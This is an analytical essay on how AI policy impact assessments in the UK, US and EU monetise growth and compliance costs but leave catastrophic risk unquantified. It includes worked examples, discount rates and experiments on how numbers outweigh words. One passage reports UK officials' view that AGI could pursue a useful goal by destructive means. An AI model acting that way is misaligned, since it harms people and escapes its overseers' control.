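# Quantified benefits and unquantified catastrophic risks in AI policy analysis

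## How policy analyses count costs and benefits, and what they leave uncounted

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists the good and bad effects of each policy option, values as many of them as possible in money, and compares the totals. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all expect a similar analysis before a government adopts a major rule. The official document that sets out the expected effects is called an impact assessment, or a "regulatory analysis" in American agencies. The totals include only monetised effects, those given a money value. Analysts describe unquantified effects in words in the surrounding text.

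Policy documents on artificial intelligence often give figures for economic growth, savings in public services and the cost of complying with a rule, but describe catastrophic risk only in words. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or national economic collapse, up to human extinction. Anyone who writes or judges such a document needs to know how much of this difference reflects the evidence and how much reflects analysts' habits. The first step is to look at the arithmetic.

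### One small rule, worked through

Suppose a government is considering a rule that every portable gas heater must have an automatic cut-off switch. Heaters now kill six people a year. Some makers have begun fitting switches on their own, and the analyst expects deaths to fall to four a year without the rule. This forecast of what would happen without the policy is called the counterfactual. With the rule, deaths would fall to two a year. The analyst therefore credits the rule with preventing two deaths a year, although deaths would fall by four in total.

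To compare two deaths with a cost in dollars, the analyst needs the value of a statistical life, the amount a government uses to value a small reduction in many people's risk of death, per death avoided. Suppose two million people use these heaters, and each would pay $10 a year to cut their own risk of dying by one in a million. Together they would pay $20 million for two fewer deaths, or $10 million per death avoided. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a manual for federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, put the usual American figure at $10 million to $12 million in 2022. According to the circular, the figure does not price any identifiable person's life and does not apply to very large changes in one person's risk.

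If the rule's benefits of $20 million a year last three years, they total $60 million before discounting. The costs total $50 million, all at the start: $44 million for redesigned heaters and $6 million for the warmth lost by households that find the new models too expensive and go without.

Because people generally prefer money now to money later, analysts discount future amounts, dividing each by a factor that grows with time. At a rate of 7 per cent, the heater rule's $20 million benefit counts as $18.7 million today if it comes next year, $17.5 million if it comes the year after, and $16.3 million in the third year. These discounted benefits add up to $52.5 million, and subtracting the cost leaves $2.5 million. This is the rule's net present value, its monetised benefits minus its monetised costs, with future amounts discounted to today. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA,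 the White House office that reviews federal rules, uses the same method to record a continuing $200 million cost that starts a year later as $187 million.

At a discount rate of 2 per cent instead of 7, the net present value would be $7.7 million. The gap widens for benefits further in the future. A benefit of $20 million fifty years from now is worth about $7.4 million today at 2 per cent and about $0.7 million at 7 per cent, so the choice of rate matters a good deal for any policy meant to prevent a disaster decades away.

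A faulty heater could also set fire to an apartment block and kill a hundred people. This is a tail risk, a very large loss with a low or unknown probability. Suppose the rule cuts the annual chance of such a fire from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, then falls from one death a year to half a death. At $10 million per death, that reduction is worth $5 million a year, or $13.1 million over three years after discounting, and it raises the net present value from $2.5 million to $15.6 million. If nobody has estimated the chance of such a fire, the analyst describes the risk in a sentence and the headline figure stays at $2.5 million.

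### Why the benefits of AI appear as costs

The $6 million of lost warmth is the smallest item in the example, but it illustrates a reversal that confuses many readers of AI policy. Warmth is the benefit of a heater, so losing some of it is a cost of a rule that restricts heaters. The rule's benefits are the fires and deaths it prevents.

The same happens with a rule that requires developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Its costs are the expense of testing plus any growth, medical discoveries or public savings that the rule delays or prevents. Its benefits are the accidents and misuse avoided through testing. A policy that promotes AI, such as a subsidy or the repeal of the testing rule, reverses this, so that growth, discoveries and savings count as benefits, and accidents and misuse count as costs.

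| Policy under analysis | Growth and savings from AI | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requiring tests before release | Cost: the part the rule delays or prevents | Benefit: the part the rule removes |
| A subsidy for AI, or repeal of the tests | Benefit: the part the policy adds | Cost: the part the policy adds |

In the analysis of an AI rule, "unquantified benefits" may well mean avoided catastrophes, which a reader will not find listed among the costs. This applies to the UK government's 2023 impact assessment on AI regulation, which the next section examines.

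For both costs and benefits, only the change a rule makes counts. If a rule delays a model by three months, its cost is three months of that model's value, which is far less than the total value of AI. If a rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it gets credit only for that reduction. Advocates on either side sometimes count all of AI's promise or all of its danger, when a rule affects only part of it.

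### What official guidance asks for when an effect has no price

American agencies have worked from Circular A-4 since 2003. Every version has told analysts to put a money value on an effect if they can, count it in physical units (deaths, tonnes, hours) if they cannot, and describe it in words as a last resort. An effect counted in deaths but not given a money value is still missing from the total. Where such effects look important, the 2003 circular tells analysts to run a break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm a policy would have to prevent to cover its cost (a later section works through this method). It also tells them to say which of the effects without a money value matter most, and why.

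The 2023 revision kept this guidance and said more about uncertainty. OMB warned that a total that omits important effects can mislead, and that the option with the highest monetised total may then not be the best. It told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because the estimate would be highly uncertain, since omission implies a value of zero and a rough estimate from the available evidence is often closer to the truth. In the same passage, OMB urged particular care with effects that are "highly speculative", so agencies could not publish just any estimate.

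For catastrophic risks, the revised circular suggested that analysts could show how much a rule would have to change an event's probability for its benefits to cover its costs. This applies when they know roughly how much damage the event would do but not how far the rule would change its probability. The circular gave little weight to worst-case figures alone, because they don't show how likely other outcomes are. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, it asked for a probability distribution of costs and benefits where feasible, with expert elicitation (a structured method for collecting and combining specialists' probability judgements) to fill gaps in the data. Where the science could not support probabilities, it accepted a set of scenarios without them.

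The economist Kenkel, commenting on the draft, praised many of the updates but objected that its handling of non-monetised effects, among other things, departed from standard practice, in which the analysis tests whether a rule fixes a market failure and improves efficiency. The objection has some force, because a manual that gives agencies more freedom to weigh effects that have no price also makes it easier for them to reach the answer they already preferred.

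The revision lasted little more than a year. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), that told OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), one of the draft revision's eight peer reviewers, confirms the return to the 2003 version in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, and thinks the old circular still gives useful guidance but could have been improved. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, a campaign group that follows federal environmental data, cited experts who say that the law requires peer review of such guidance. It reported that nearly ten months after the order, OMB had not called for any.

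The 2003 circular therefore now applies in the United States. It lacks the 2023 version's passage on catastrophic events and explicit warning against dropping uncertain effects, but it also asks for break-even analysis and for a formal treatment of uncertainty in billion-dollar rules. For anyone counting distant harms, the lower discount rate is the larger practical loss. The 2003 circular uses 7 per cent, with 3 per cent alongside it, while the final 2023 version set a default of 2.0 per cent, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Raising the rate from 2 to 7 per cent removes two thirds of the heater rule's net present value.

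The same order also added a second test. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and the total added cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the director of OMB sets each agency a cost allowance. These limits apply only to costs, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe would use up as much of the allowance as an equally expensive rule that prevented nothing. The order exempts rules issued for military, national security or homeland security functions, so the treatment of an AI safety rule may depend on which function the government says it serves.

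The UK government's equivalent manual is *The Green Book (2026)*, whose current edition dates from February 2026 and covers regulation as well as spending. It calls the counterfactual "business as usual" and requires analysts to keep it as a benchmark through to the final comparison. It separates "monetisable" from "unmonetisable" effects and says that ranking options by money totals is not enough to make a decision. The recommended summary table has places for both kinds of effect and for risks and uncertainties. Analysts should also calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption must change before an option is no longer worth the money. Because appraisals tend to be over-optimistic, analysts must raise their estimates of costs and lower their estimates of benefits, a requirement that bears on forecasts of what AI will deliver.

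The UK discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophe. Cordes gives the rate as 3.5 per cent, made up of 1.5 per cent for time preference plus expected growth of 2.0 per cent multiplied by 1.0, the factor for how quickly extra income loses its value to people. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting splits the 1.5 per cent into 0.5 per cent for impatience and 1.0 per cent for "catastrophic risk". The latter covers disruptions, such as natural disasters, that have no direct connection with the proposal, and a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy. Compounded over fifty years, that 1.0 per cent reduces the value of a benefit by about two fifths. The possibility of disaster therefore lowers the weight given to future benefits, at a constant rate that no policy can alter. An analyst appraising a policy meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe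 has to enter the reduction separately, as a benefit. The discount rate may change, and anyone using these figures should check them against HM Treasury's *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026), which contains the findings and recommendations of an independent review.

The European Commission issued its Better Regulation guidelines in 2021 and revised the longer accompanying toolbox in 2023. They also call for figures where these are feasible and proportionate, and for a reasoned description elsewhere, but they rely less on a single total than the American circular does. Analysts compare options on effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other EU policy, and the toolbox accepts multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several criteria without converting them all into euros. This gives a catastrophic risk without a monetary estimate a better chance of affecting the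 ranking. The Commission also has a "one in, one out" policy of offsetting new burdens on businesses and citizens by removing old ones, so it has a continuing need for burden estimates.

### Why growth gets a number and catastrophe does not

These manuals contain no instruction to assign a monetary value to growth but describe catastrophe only in words. Analysts do this because of the subject matter and the way their offices work, and some of these reasons are better than others.

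The best reason for leaving catastrophic AI risks uncounted is that no such catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past cases from which to work out a rate. They can estimate the cost of a testing rule, by contrast, by asking a dozen firms what they pay their engineers. Analysts would also have to estimate how much a particular rule changes the probability of disaster, which is harder still than estimating the probability itself. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in a million. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $10 billion a year for the first and $10 million for the second, and there is no record that could settle the disagreement. Later sections call this deep uncertainty. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that rules on AI do not fit standard cost-benefit analysis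 easily. They favour a cautious approach in which governments expand, revise or abandon rules as evidence comes in.

That is a good reason not to give a single confident figure, but it does not justify counting an unquantified effect as zero in the total. It also raises a problem for the benefit estimates.

Analysts can estimate growth quickly because they have decades of national accounts and ready-made economic models that turn an assumption about productivity into a change in national income. For small changes in a familiar economy, these estimates may be good. But the accounts record the effects of earlier technologies, which AI may not resemble, so a forecast of what AI will add to output over the next decade is uncertain even when the figure is precise. If the lack of precedent disqualifies an estimate of catastrophe, it should also weaken the long-range growth forecast. Estimates of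 compliance costs have much less of this problem, since they rest on wages and hours that analysts can check.

Official templates account for another part of the gap, mostly through the conventions they follow. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026) gives an example from tax policy. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of them, the official analysis included only one economic effect, a $163 million reduction in businesses' paperwork costs. It left out the tax revenue because the standard method treats a tax payment as a transfer, in which the government's gain cancels the taxpayer's loss. Economists have a principled argument for excluding transfers, but no such argument exists for excluding catastrophes. The case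 still shows that an analysis can be done correctly by the standard method and omit a rule's main effect.

The body that commissions an analysis also influences what gets counted, mostly through the question it asks. A ministry with a growth target asks about growth. A government that caps regulatory costs needs a cost figure for every rule, so it sets up guidance and a database to get one. Unless some office has to estimate the harm prevented, analysts will spend their limited time on the figures someone has requested, which explains the gap but doesn't justify it.

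Readers can test whether a stated reason for leaving an effect unquantified is sound or just a habit by checking whether analysts apply it to both costs and benefits. An assessment is inconsistent if it describes catastrophe only in words because "the evidence is too speculative" but forecasts ten years of AI-driven growth to the nearest billion. An assessment that quantifies compliance costs but describes both distant growth and catastrophe only in words is consistent, though it may still be unhelpful.

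The effort required can also be a fair reason to leave a risk unquantified. The UK government asks for analysis in proportion to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, so a rule on labelling chatbots in a council office doesn't need an estimate of extinction risk. By the same principle, the analysis of a rule on the most capable models whose declared purpose is to prevent a disaster should give more work to assessing the risk of that disaster than to assessing the paperwork.

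## Finding what an AI policy document has counted

To apply that test, a reader first has to know which effects the document quantifies and which it does not. This information is often scattered, with a growth figure on the cover, the assumption behind it in an annex, and a catastrophe in a paragraph on market failure. The procedure below brings these together, starting from the policy and its counterfactual.

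1. List every effect that the authors name. Read the problem statement, footnotes and annexes as well as the tables, because authors tend to describe the worst harms when they explain why a policy is needed, and may not return to them.
2. Mark each effect as monetised, counted but not monetised, or described in words. A grade such as "low" or "high" belongs with the words unless the authors attach a range to it.
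3. Note the source, time horizon and assumed level of AI capability for each effect. Trace a figure back until it reaches a survey, a model or somebody's judgement.
4. Check which effects enter the total, by adding up the monetised items and comparing the sum with the headline. Some effects have a money value and still stay outside it.

Capability is the hardest item to fill in because authors seldom state it. It matters because forecasts of very fast growth assume very capable AI, which also makes some catastrophes more likely. An analysis that weighs the benefits of powerful future systems against the risks of today's chatbots is comparing two different technologies.

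### The UK impact assessment of March 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) is a good test case because the department published its assumptions and its confidence in each. The document was a consultation draft, and the department expected to improve the figures before a final version.

The department compared three options with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow a set of AI principles voluntarily. Option 2 would give those regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles and add central staff to coordinate them. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator and impose binding requirements copied from the European Union's AI Act as drafted in April 2021. In the do-nothing case, Britain makes no new rules and the EU carries on with its draft. The department estimated costs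 and benefits over ten years, discounted at 3.5 per cent.

The net present values are -£167.6 million, -£351.1 million and -£7,510.1 million for options 1 to 3. Doing nothing has a value of zero by definition, so on the totals alone it was the best option. The department preferred option 2 and justified it with a separate red, amber and green rating against its policy objectives.

Applied to option 3, the procedure gives the following list.

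| Effect of option 3 | How the department states it | Mark | In the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' compliance costs | £6,664.0m | Monetised | Yes |
| Profit lost through banned systems and business closures | £483.7m | Monetised | Yes |
| Setting up and running the regulator | £385.3m | Monetised | Yes |
| Firms' time spent learning the rules | £33.7m | Monetised | Yes |
| Higher demand for AI through public trust | £56.7m | Monetised | Yes |
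| Clearer rules for business | "Medium", with £2bn to £4bn a year of extra AI spending as a guide | Partly monetised | No |
| Harmless AI uses that consumers lose | "High" | Words | No |
| Higher prices for consumers | "Medium" | Words | No |
| Reduced AI risks and harms | "High", with a £100m example on discrimination | Partly monetised | No |
| Better-informed choices, higher-quality AI | "High" for each | Words | No |
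| Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation | A discussion in the problem statement | Words | No |

The five monetised rows together give the headline figure, allowing for rounding. The summary page misprints the business net present value of option 2 as "-£2.1.6m".

Compliance makes up 88 per cent of option 3's costs. The department calculated this cost by multiplying about £37,000 for each high-risk AI system, a figure from a study for the European Commission, by the number of systems that firms run. For options 1 and 2 it assumed that firms would bear 10 per cent of the European cost. It rated this assumption red, its lowest grade, and commented "No evidence to support this estimate". It made the same comment about the share of firms it expected to act, which under option 2 is 80 per cent of 3,269 AI businesses and 10 per cent of the 431,671 businesses that use AI. The £201.9 million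 compliance cost of the preferred option is therefore based largely on guesses, though the department was open about that.

The only monetised benefit depends on a longer series of estimates. Experts judged that option 3 would raise consumers' trust in AI by 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The department kept 40 per cent of that change, because regulation affects two of the five kinds of risk that shoppers perceive. It multiplied the result by 0.12, a measure of how much perceived risk changes people's intention to buy, then by the AI sector's revenue of about £11.2 billion and by a profit margin of 10 per cent. This gives £4.2 million of extra profit in 2023. Better data sharing adds another £0.1 million, and the two total £56.7 million over ten years. The 0.12 comes from research on online shopping, and the department rated both that number and the change in trust red.

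The department argued that it treated harm differently because AI risks are numerous and depend on context, and because many of them, such as bias, are not financial and have no money estimates in the literature. These difficulties are real, but weak evidence cannot explain why only some rows were monetised, since the department multiplied several red-rated assumptions together to estimate a sum of money for business.

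The department did put a figure on one harm. A 2018 study had estimated that workplace discrimination cost the British economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1 per cent of that and regulation cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by a tenth, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. The department printed this as a case study and kept it out of the total. It also could not say what period the £100 million covered, because the original study was no longer online. The period matters enough to change the sign of the result. A single £100 million would leave option 2 about £250 million short of breaking even. If the sum were annual, ten years of it would be worth about £830 million after discounting, more than twice option 2's shortfall. Neither figure would be a sound estimate, because the 1 per cent and the tenth are both hypothetical.

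The department also left a large business benefit out of the total. It expected British firms to spend £119 billion on AI in 2025 in its central scenario and £139 billion in its upside one. It assumed that better regulation might deliver 10 to 20 per cent of the difference, which gives the £2 billion to £4 billion in the table. Leaving this out was reasonable, because spending is a cost to the buyer as well as income to the seller.

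#### Where the existential risk went

Department for Science, Innovation & Technology officials discussed catastrophic risks when explaining why government should intervene. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence, and described two ways it could lead to disaster. Somebody could program such a system to do something devastating, or the system could pursue a useful goal by destructive means. They concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate these risks.

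They classed this as an externality, a cost that falls on "impacted third parties" who neither sell the AI system nor use it. But the table of benefits has headings only for businesses and consumers. Reduced harm appears under consumers, with workplace discrimination as the worked example. Harm to third parties is part of the case for regulation but has no row of its own in the table, so it could not be given even a rating of "high".

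The time horizons and capability levels also differ. The cost estimates cover software that a few thousand firms sell and several hundred thousand use, with more firms and systems each year for a decade. The AGI passage concerns a technology whose arrival date experts widely dispute, according to the department. The cost figures include no assumption about what AI will be able to do in the tenth year.

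#### What the sensitivity tests vary

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the total under different assumptions, and is a good place to look for effects that the total leaves out. The department varied the number of firms affected, the number of AI systems in each firm, the share of systems classed as high-risk, and the growth in demand. For option 3, the net present value ranges from -£4,354.2 million, if fewer firms have to act, to -£21,861.1 million, if 33 per cent of systems count as high-risk instead of 8 per cent. Changing the demand assumptions moves it by at most £131 million.

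No test varies the amount of harm prevented, because the department had no figure for it. The department treated uncertainty about costs as a further argument against option 3, since the burden on business might be much larger than estimated. The harm might also be much larger, but that uncertainty had no equivalent effect on the arithmetic. The officials did acknowledge that the potential impacts could not be accurately estimated at that stage, and they wrote that the wide swings in the demand figure were a reason to give the qualitative analysis real weight.

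Readers of the draft noticed the gap at the time. The UK government's later response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, summarises 64 written replies on the impact assessment. More than half disagreed that the case for intervention fully covered current and future harms. Nearly half thought that it did not deal adequately with every risk, and many of these pointed to unexpected harms or to existential and systemic risks. People who answer a consultation select themselves, so these shares are weak evidence of wider opinion. The department's plan for better figures was narrower than these concerns. It was running an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect shoppers' choices online.

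### The consultants' report behind the assessment

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did much of the modelling, explains more explicitly why harm has no figure in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). To value harm prevention, an analyst needs to know what a harmful event costs and how many such events a rule would prevent. Frontier found some evidence on cost. An Australian study put online harassment and cyberhate at 3.7 billion Australian dollars, and an American one put the worldwide cost of fake news at about $78 billion. Frontier found no usable evidence on the number of events prevented, because AI causes harm through many mechanisms that are complex and often opaque. It could not even judge which of its two regulatory scenarios would prevent more harm.

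The missing quantity is therefore the rule's effect, not the size of the problem. An auditor should record the two separately, because the remedies differ. An analyst can look for a valuation if the cost of an event is missing, but needs trials, comparisons between countries or expert judgement to estimate a rule's effect. Break-even analysis is a third option, and a later section applies it to the UK totals.

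Frontier Economics asked readers to consider its two kinds of result together, since a main purpose of regulating AI is to remove harmful outcomes and its model does not include that. It warned that it is "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis", and that a reader who did so would conclude that AI regulation brings only costs.

The UK analysis also lists costs that it leaves out of its total. Workers who leave AI firms may move to less productive jobs. Other industries that buy AI would lose some of its value, research might move abroad, and differences between national rules would hamper trade. Counting these costs would make regulation look worse, so a critic who adds only the uncounted harms from AI to the total has corrected only some of the omissions.

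The report's headings for harm are discrimination, social manipulation, online harm, pricing and market volatility, privacy, and "other". The last heading covers social scoring and automated weapons, which Frontier set aside as too sensitive for the study. None of the headings covers a loss on the scale of mass death, so such losses were already missing from the commissioned research when officials drew up their own tables.

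### Europe: the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The British assessment and the other documents in this section are examples, so they cannot show how common the asymmetry is.

Most of the cost figures in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the proposed AI Act came from a separate supporting study. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises that study for calculating only the total cost of compliance and leaving out the effects on prices, consumer trust and the market when regulators ban a system. British officials took from the supporting study a range of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for compliance in 2025. They noted that the EU expected reduced harm and the prospect of setting the global standard to balance the cost, but they gave no figure for either benefit.

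Once a cost has a number, other people can cite it without its assumptions. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, announced that the Act would add 17 per cent to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the research institute that worked on the supporting study, replied that this misused its estimate. The Center had apparently taken the 17 per cent from an upper bound that covered every AI system and made no allowance for work that firms already do, then multiplied it by the highest forecast of AI investment over several years.

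An audit with columns for source and time horizon would catch this. The €30 billion is a sum over several years and the €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion is for one year, so even correct versions of the two figures would not be directly comparable. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) notes that the Commission sometimes read the study's figures differently from its authors and excluded some categories of cost, so the study and the Commission's document need separate entries.

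The dispute over the allowance for work that firms already do is about the counterfactual, or what firms would do without the law. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission spokesperson argued that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller, on the critics' side, answered that this undermined the need for the law. The spokesperson replied that the protection of rights and safety could not depend on companies' good will. Both sides had a point, because if firms would do the work without the law, both its cost and its benefit are smaller. An assessment that assumes widespread good practice when it estimates costs, and widespread bad practice when it describes harms, uses two different counterfactuals.

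The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would loosen or delay existing rules on data, cybersecurity and AI, so avoided compliance costs count as a benefit and any lost protection counts as a cost. The European Commission's *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025) estimates savings in administrative costs of up to €5 billion by 2029. A news release from the same day, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), adds €150 billion a year from European Business Wallets, but those savings come from a separate proposal in the same package, not from the changes to the AI rules.

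Only part of the €5 billion saving concerns AI. Eunews (2025) reported that simpler technical documentation would save small and medium-sized firms at least €225 million a year. At that rate, the saving over four years would be €900 million, less than a fifth of the total.

The Omnibus would also delay the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). An audit would count this delay as a loss, equal to whatever harm the rules would have prevented in those months. The Commission's publicity responds with an assurance that the EU will uphold its highest standards of rights and safety. If the assurance is right, the loss is zero, but readers cannot confirm that from a promise. Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, *A Digital Omnibus*, distinguishes simplifying paperwork from changing the safeguards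 themselves. An auditor needs this distinction because cutting a duplicate form may do the public no harm, while postponing a safety requirement may do some, even if nobody can say how much.

A full audit should start with the staff working document, where the Commission put its supporting analysis. It would be unfair to judge that analysis by factsheets and news releases, which exist to advertise a proposal. The press figures still deserve their own audit, because they are the ones that ministers and journalists repeat.

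### Documents that score other hazards

Impact assessments might omit catastrophic AI risk simply because they have to put a monetary value on a policy. Risk registers avoid that problem because they only have to rank hazards. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register rates each acute risk on a five-point scale for likelihood and another for impact. The likelihood bands are wide, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent, so a risk can be included without a precise probability.

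AI has no entry of its own on that grid. The government discussed it among "chronic" risks, which build up over years, and in 2025 published these separately in the Chronic Risks Analysis. That division makes sense for a trend such as the gradual loss of jobs, but less sense for a sudden AI disaster, which would be an acute event like the others on the grid. An AI-assisted attack might still enter the register under another heading, such as cyber attack, so an auditor should check the other entries for AI before recording it as absent.

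The 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment from RAND, an American research organisation, covers AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid climate change. It gives no frequency for AI comparable to those that the physical record supports for asteroids and volcanoes. Readers can still see from the list that RAND considered AI to be in the same class of danger, which they could not learn from a table of compliance costs.

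### A document that errs the other way

An official analysis can also favour regulation by quantifying its benefits but not its costs. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, criticised the European Commission's assessment of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, on these grounds. According to Voss, the Commission calculated what firms would save when one set of rules replaced many national ones, but did not quantify what compliance would cost them.

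Voss was arguing against heavy costs in the AI Act, and the same paper contains a figure that also needs checking. According to the paper, a small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent would lose 40 per cent of its profit to the cost of a quality management system, the set of documented procedures that the Act requires. That implies a cost of about €400,000 for a firm that has to build such a system from scratch. Firms that already have one, or that make no high-risk AI, would face much lower costs.

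## What a missing number does to a decision

After an audit shows which effects have no money value, the next question is whether those gaps changed what the government did. A missing value sometimes changes the cost-benefit total. It may also affect which decisions anyone analyses, how people weigh figures against prose, and what the public hears. The evidence on this is uneven, and some of it suggests that cost-benefit totals matter less than their critics and defenders suppose.

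### The arithmetic of leaving an effect out

Suppose a ministry is choosing between light checks and strict tests for new AI models. Both would prevent some fraud, but only strict tests would cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster that kills a million people, from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. That would mean 20 fewer expected deaths a year, a benefit of $200 million if each prevented death is valued at $10 million.

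| Yearly effect, $ million | Light checks | Strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | -40 | -200 |
| Fraud prevented | 60 | 90 |
| Total without the disaster | 20 | -110 |
| Disaster risk removed | 0 | 200 |
| Total with the disaster | 20 | 90 |

An analyst who describes the disaster only in words has in effect entered a zero in the fourth row, as if strict tests had no effect on it. Light checks then come out ahead by $130 million, whereas strict tests come out ahead by $70 million if the estimate is included.

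Counting the missing benefit does not always change the ranking. If strict tests removed only a tenth as much risk, the extra benefit would be $20 million and light checks would still rank higher. The ranking also stays the same if both options reduce the risk equally, because both totals rise by the same amount, though the missing benefit could still decide whether either option beats doing nothing. The omission is therefore most serious when options differ sharply in how much catastrophic risk they remove, as a voluntary code and a licensing regime probably do.

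A decision-maker who reads the whole document can correct for a missing number being counted as zero in the total. British officials did so in 2023, when they preferred an option whose total was £351 million worse than doing nothing. This is harder for anyone who sees only the total or works under a rule that counts only costs.

### Decisions that nobody analyses

A government that does nothing about a risk usually produces no analysis of it. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that this is the main reason American cost-benefit analysis has done little about catastrophic risks. An agency first decides to write a rule, then analyses it and sends it to OIRA. OIRA can suggest changes to the rule, but it has little say over which rules an agency takes up. Nobody has to compare the rule with those the agency never started. Better methods for valuing catastrophes would therefore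 help only with risks an agency had already chosen to address.

The law has the same bias against action. An agency that acts must gather data, consult the public and defend its reasons in court. Courts can in principle order an agency to act, but according to Livermore the burden on those who ask for such an order is so heavy that the power is almost never useful.

This would matter little if agencies were always eager to regulate, since review would then only have to trim their excesses. Livermore finds that view too simple, though some economists hold roughly that view on the theory that officials want larger budgets and wider powers. Senior officials' pay does not rise with their agency's budget, and a major rule takes years of work that a court may throw out.

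Catastrophic risks have other disadvantages in policy analysis. No agency does for advanced AI what the Environmental Protection Agency does for pollution. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not yet been born, so they cannot vote. People also tend to ignore very small probabilities, even though these add up over time. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening over 50,000 years.

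Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order it, OIRA would run it with a group drawn from other agencies, and the public could comment. Its staff would look across all catastrophic risks for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including rules, research funding and new legislation. They would clear the backlog of neglected risks first, then repeat the review regularly.

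OIRA has done similar things on a smaller scale. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, one of which advanced trans fat labelling on food. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies review their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

Livermore admits that these exercises may have drawn staff away from better projects, and says that OIRA would need more money for a new one. The reviewers would also judge measures by cost and benefit, so they would soon need the probabilities that AI analysts lack. The advantage is that somebody would have to write down why the government was not acting. Current American policy, by contrast, is to repeal ten rules for each new one. Livermore criticised the previous version, which required two repeals, because it did not consider net benefits.

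### How people weigh numbers against words

Even when a minister reads an entire analysis, the figures may get more attention than the prose. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested this tendency, which they call "quantification fixation", in 21 preregistered experiments. Eight are in the main article (9,303 participants) and 13 are in a supplement (13,936 participants).

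In the standard design, each participant chose between two options, each better on one of two qualities. The researchers showed one quality, picked at random, as a number and the other as words, symbols or a bar graph. The options stayed the same, so the groups would have chosen alike if format made no difference. The table shows the share of participants who picked a given option under each format in the eight main experiments.

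| Choice | Participants compared | Option's stronger quality shown as a number | Its weaker quality shown as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference location | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker to hire, with a cash bonus at stake | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, real donation, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
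| Public works project, round scores | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Charity, real donation, US national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The number shifted choices by 9 to 30 percentage points. The reported effects range from 0.245 for the hiring choice to 0.623 for the national sample on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the hiring experiment, participants who saw the less useful test score as a number made worse choices and earned 6 per cent less in bonuses.

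The promotion experiment had two further groups, one that saw both qualities as numbers and one that saw both as words. Their choices did not differ significantly (27.9 and 32.7 per cent). The distortion came from mixing the two formats. Participants did not lack information, because they had received a key to the words in which "likely" meant 70 per cent. This evidence suggests that an official could reduce the bias by presenting growth and catastrophe both in figures or both in words.

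Of the eight experiments, the one on public works is most like a government decision. Participants imagined voting on which of two parks their city should build. One would benefit the community more, and the other was more efficient. The usual shift appeared with scores such as 75/100. When the researchers wrote the same scores as awkward fractions such as 51/68, the shift disappeared, leaving a gap of 5.7 points in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues conclude that numbers gain weight partly because people find them easy to compare. In the national sample, people who felt comfortable with numbers showed a stronger bias, but actual skill with numbers made no significant difference.

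It is uncertain how far this effect applies to officials. The participants were mostly online workers filling in two- or three-minute surveys, along with visitors to university laboratories and a Chicago storefront, and none were recruited as officials. A minister has advisers, more time and a duty to give reasons, all of which may weaken the effect. But the economists and civil servants who write and read impact assessments are probably more at ease with numbers than most people, which, going by these results, would strengthen it.

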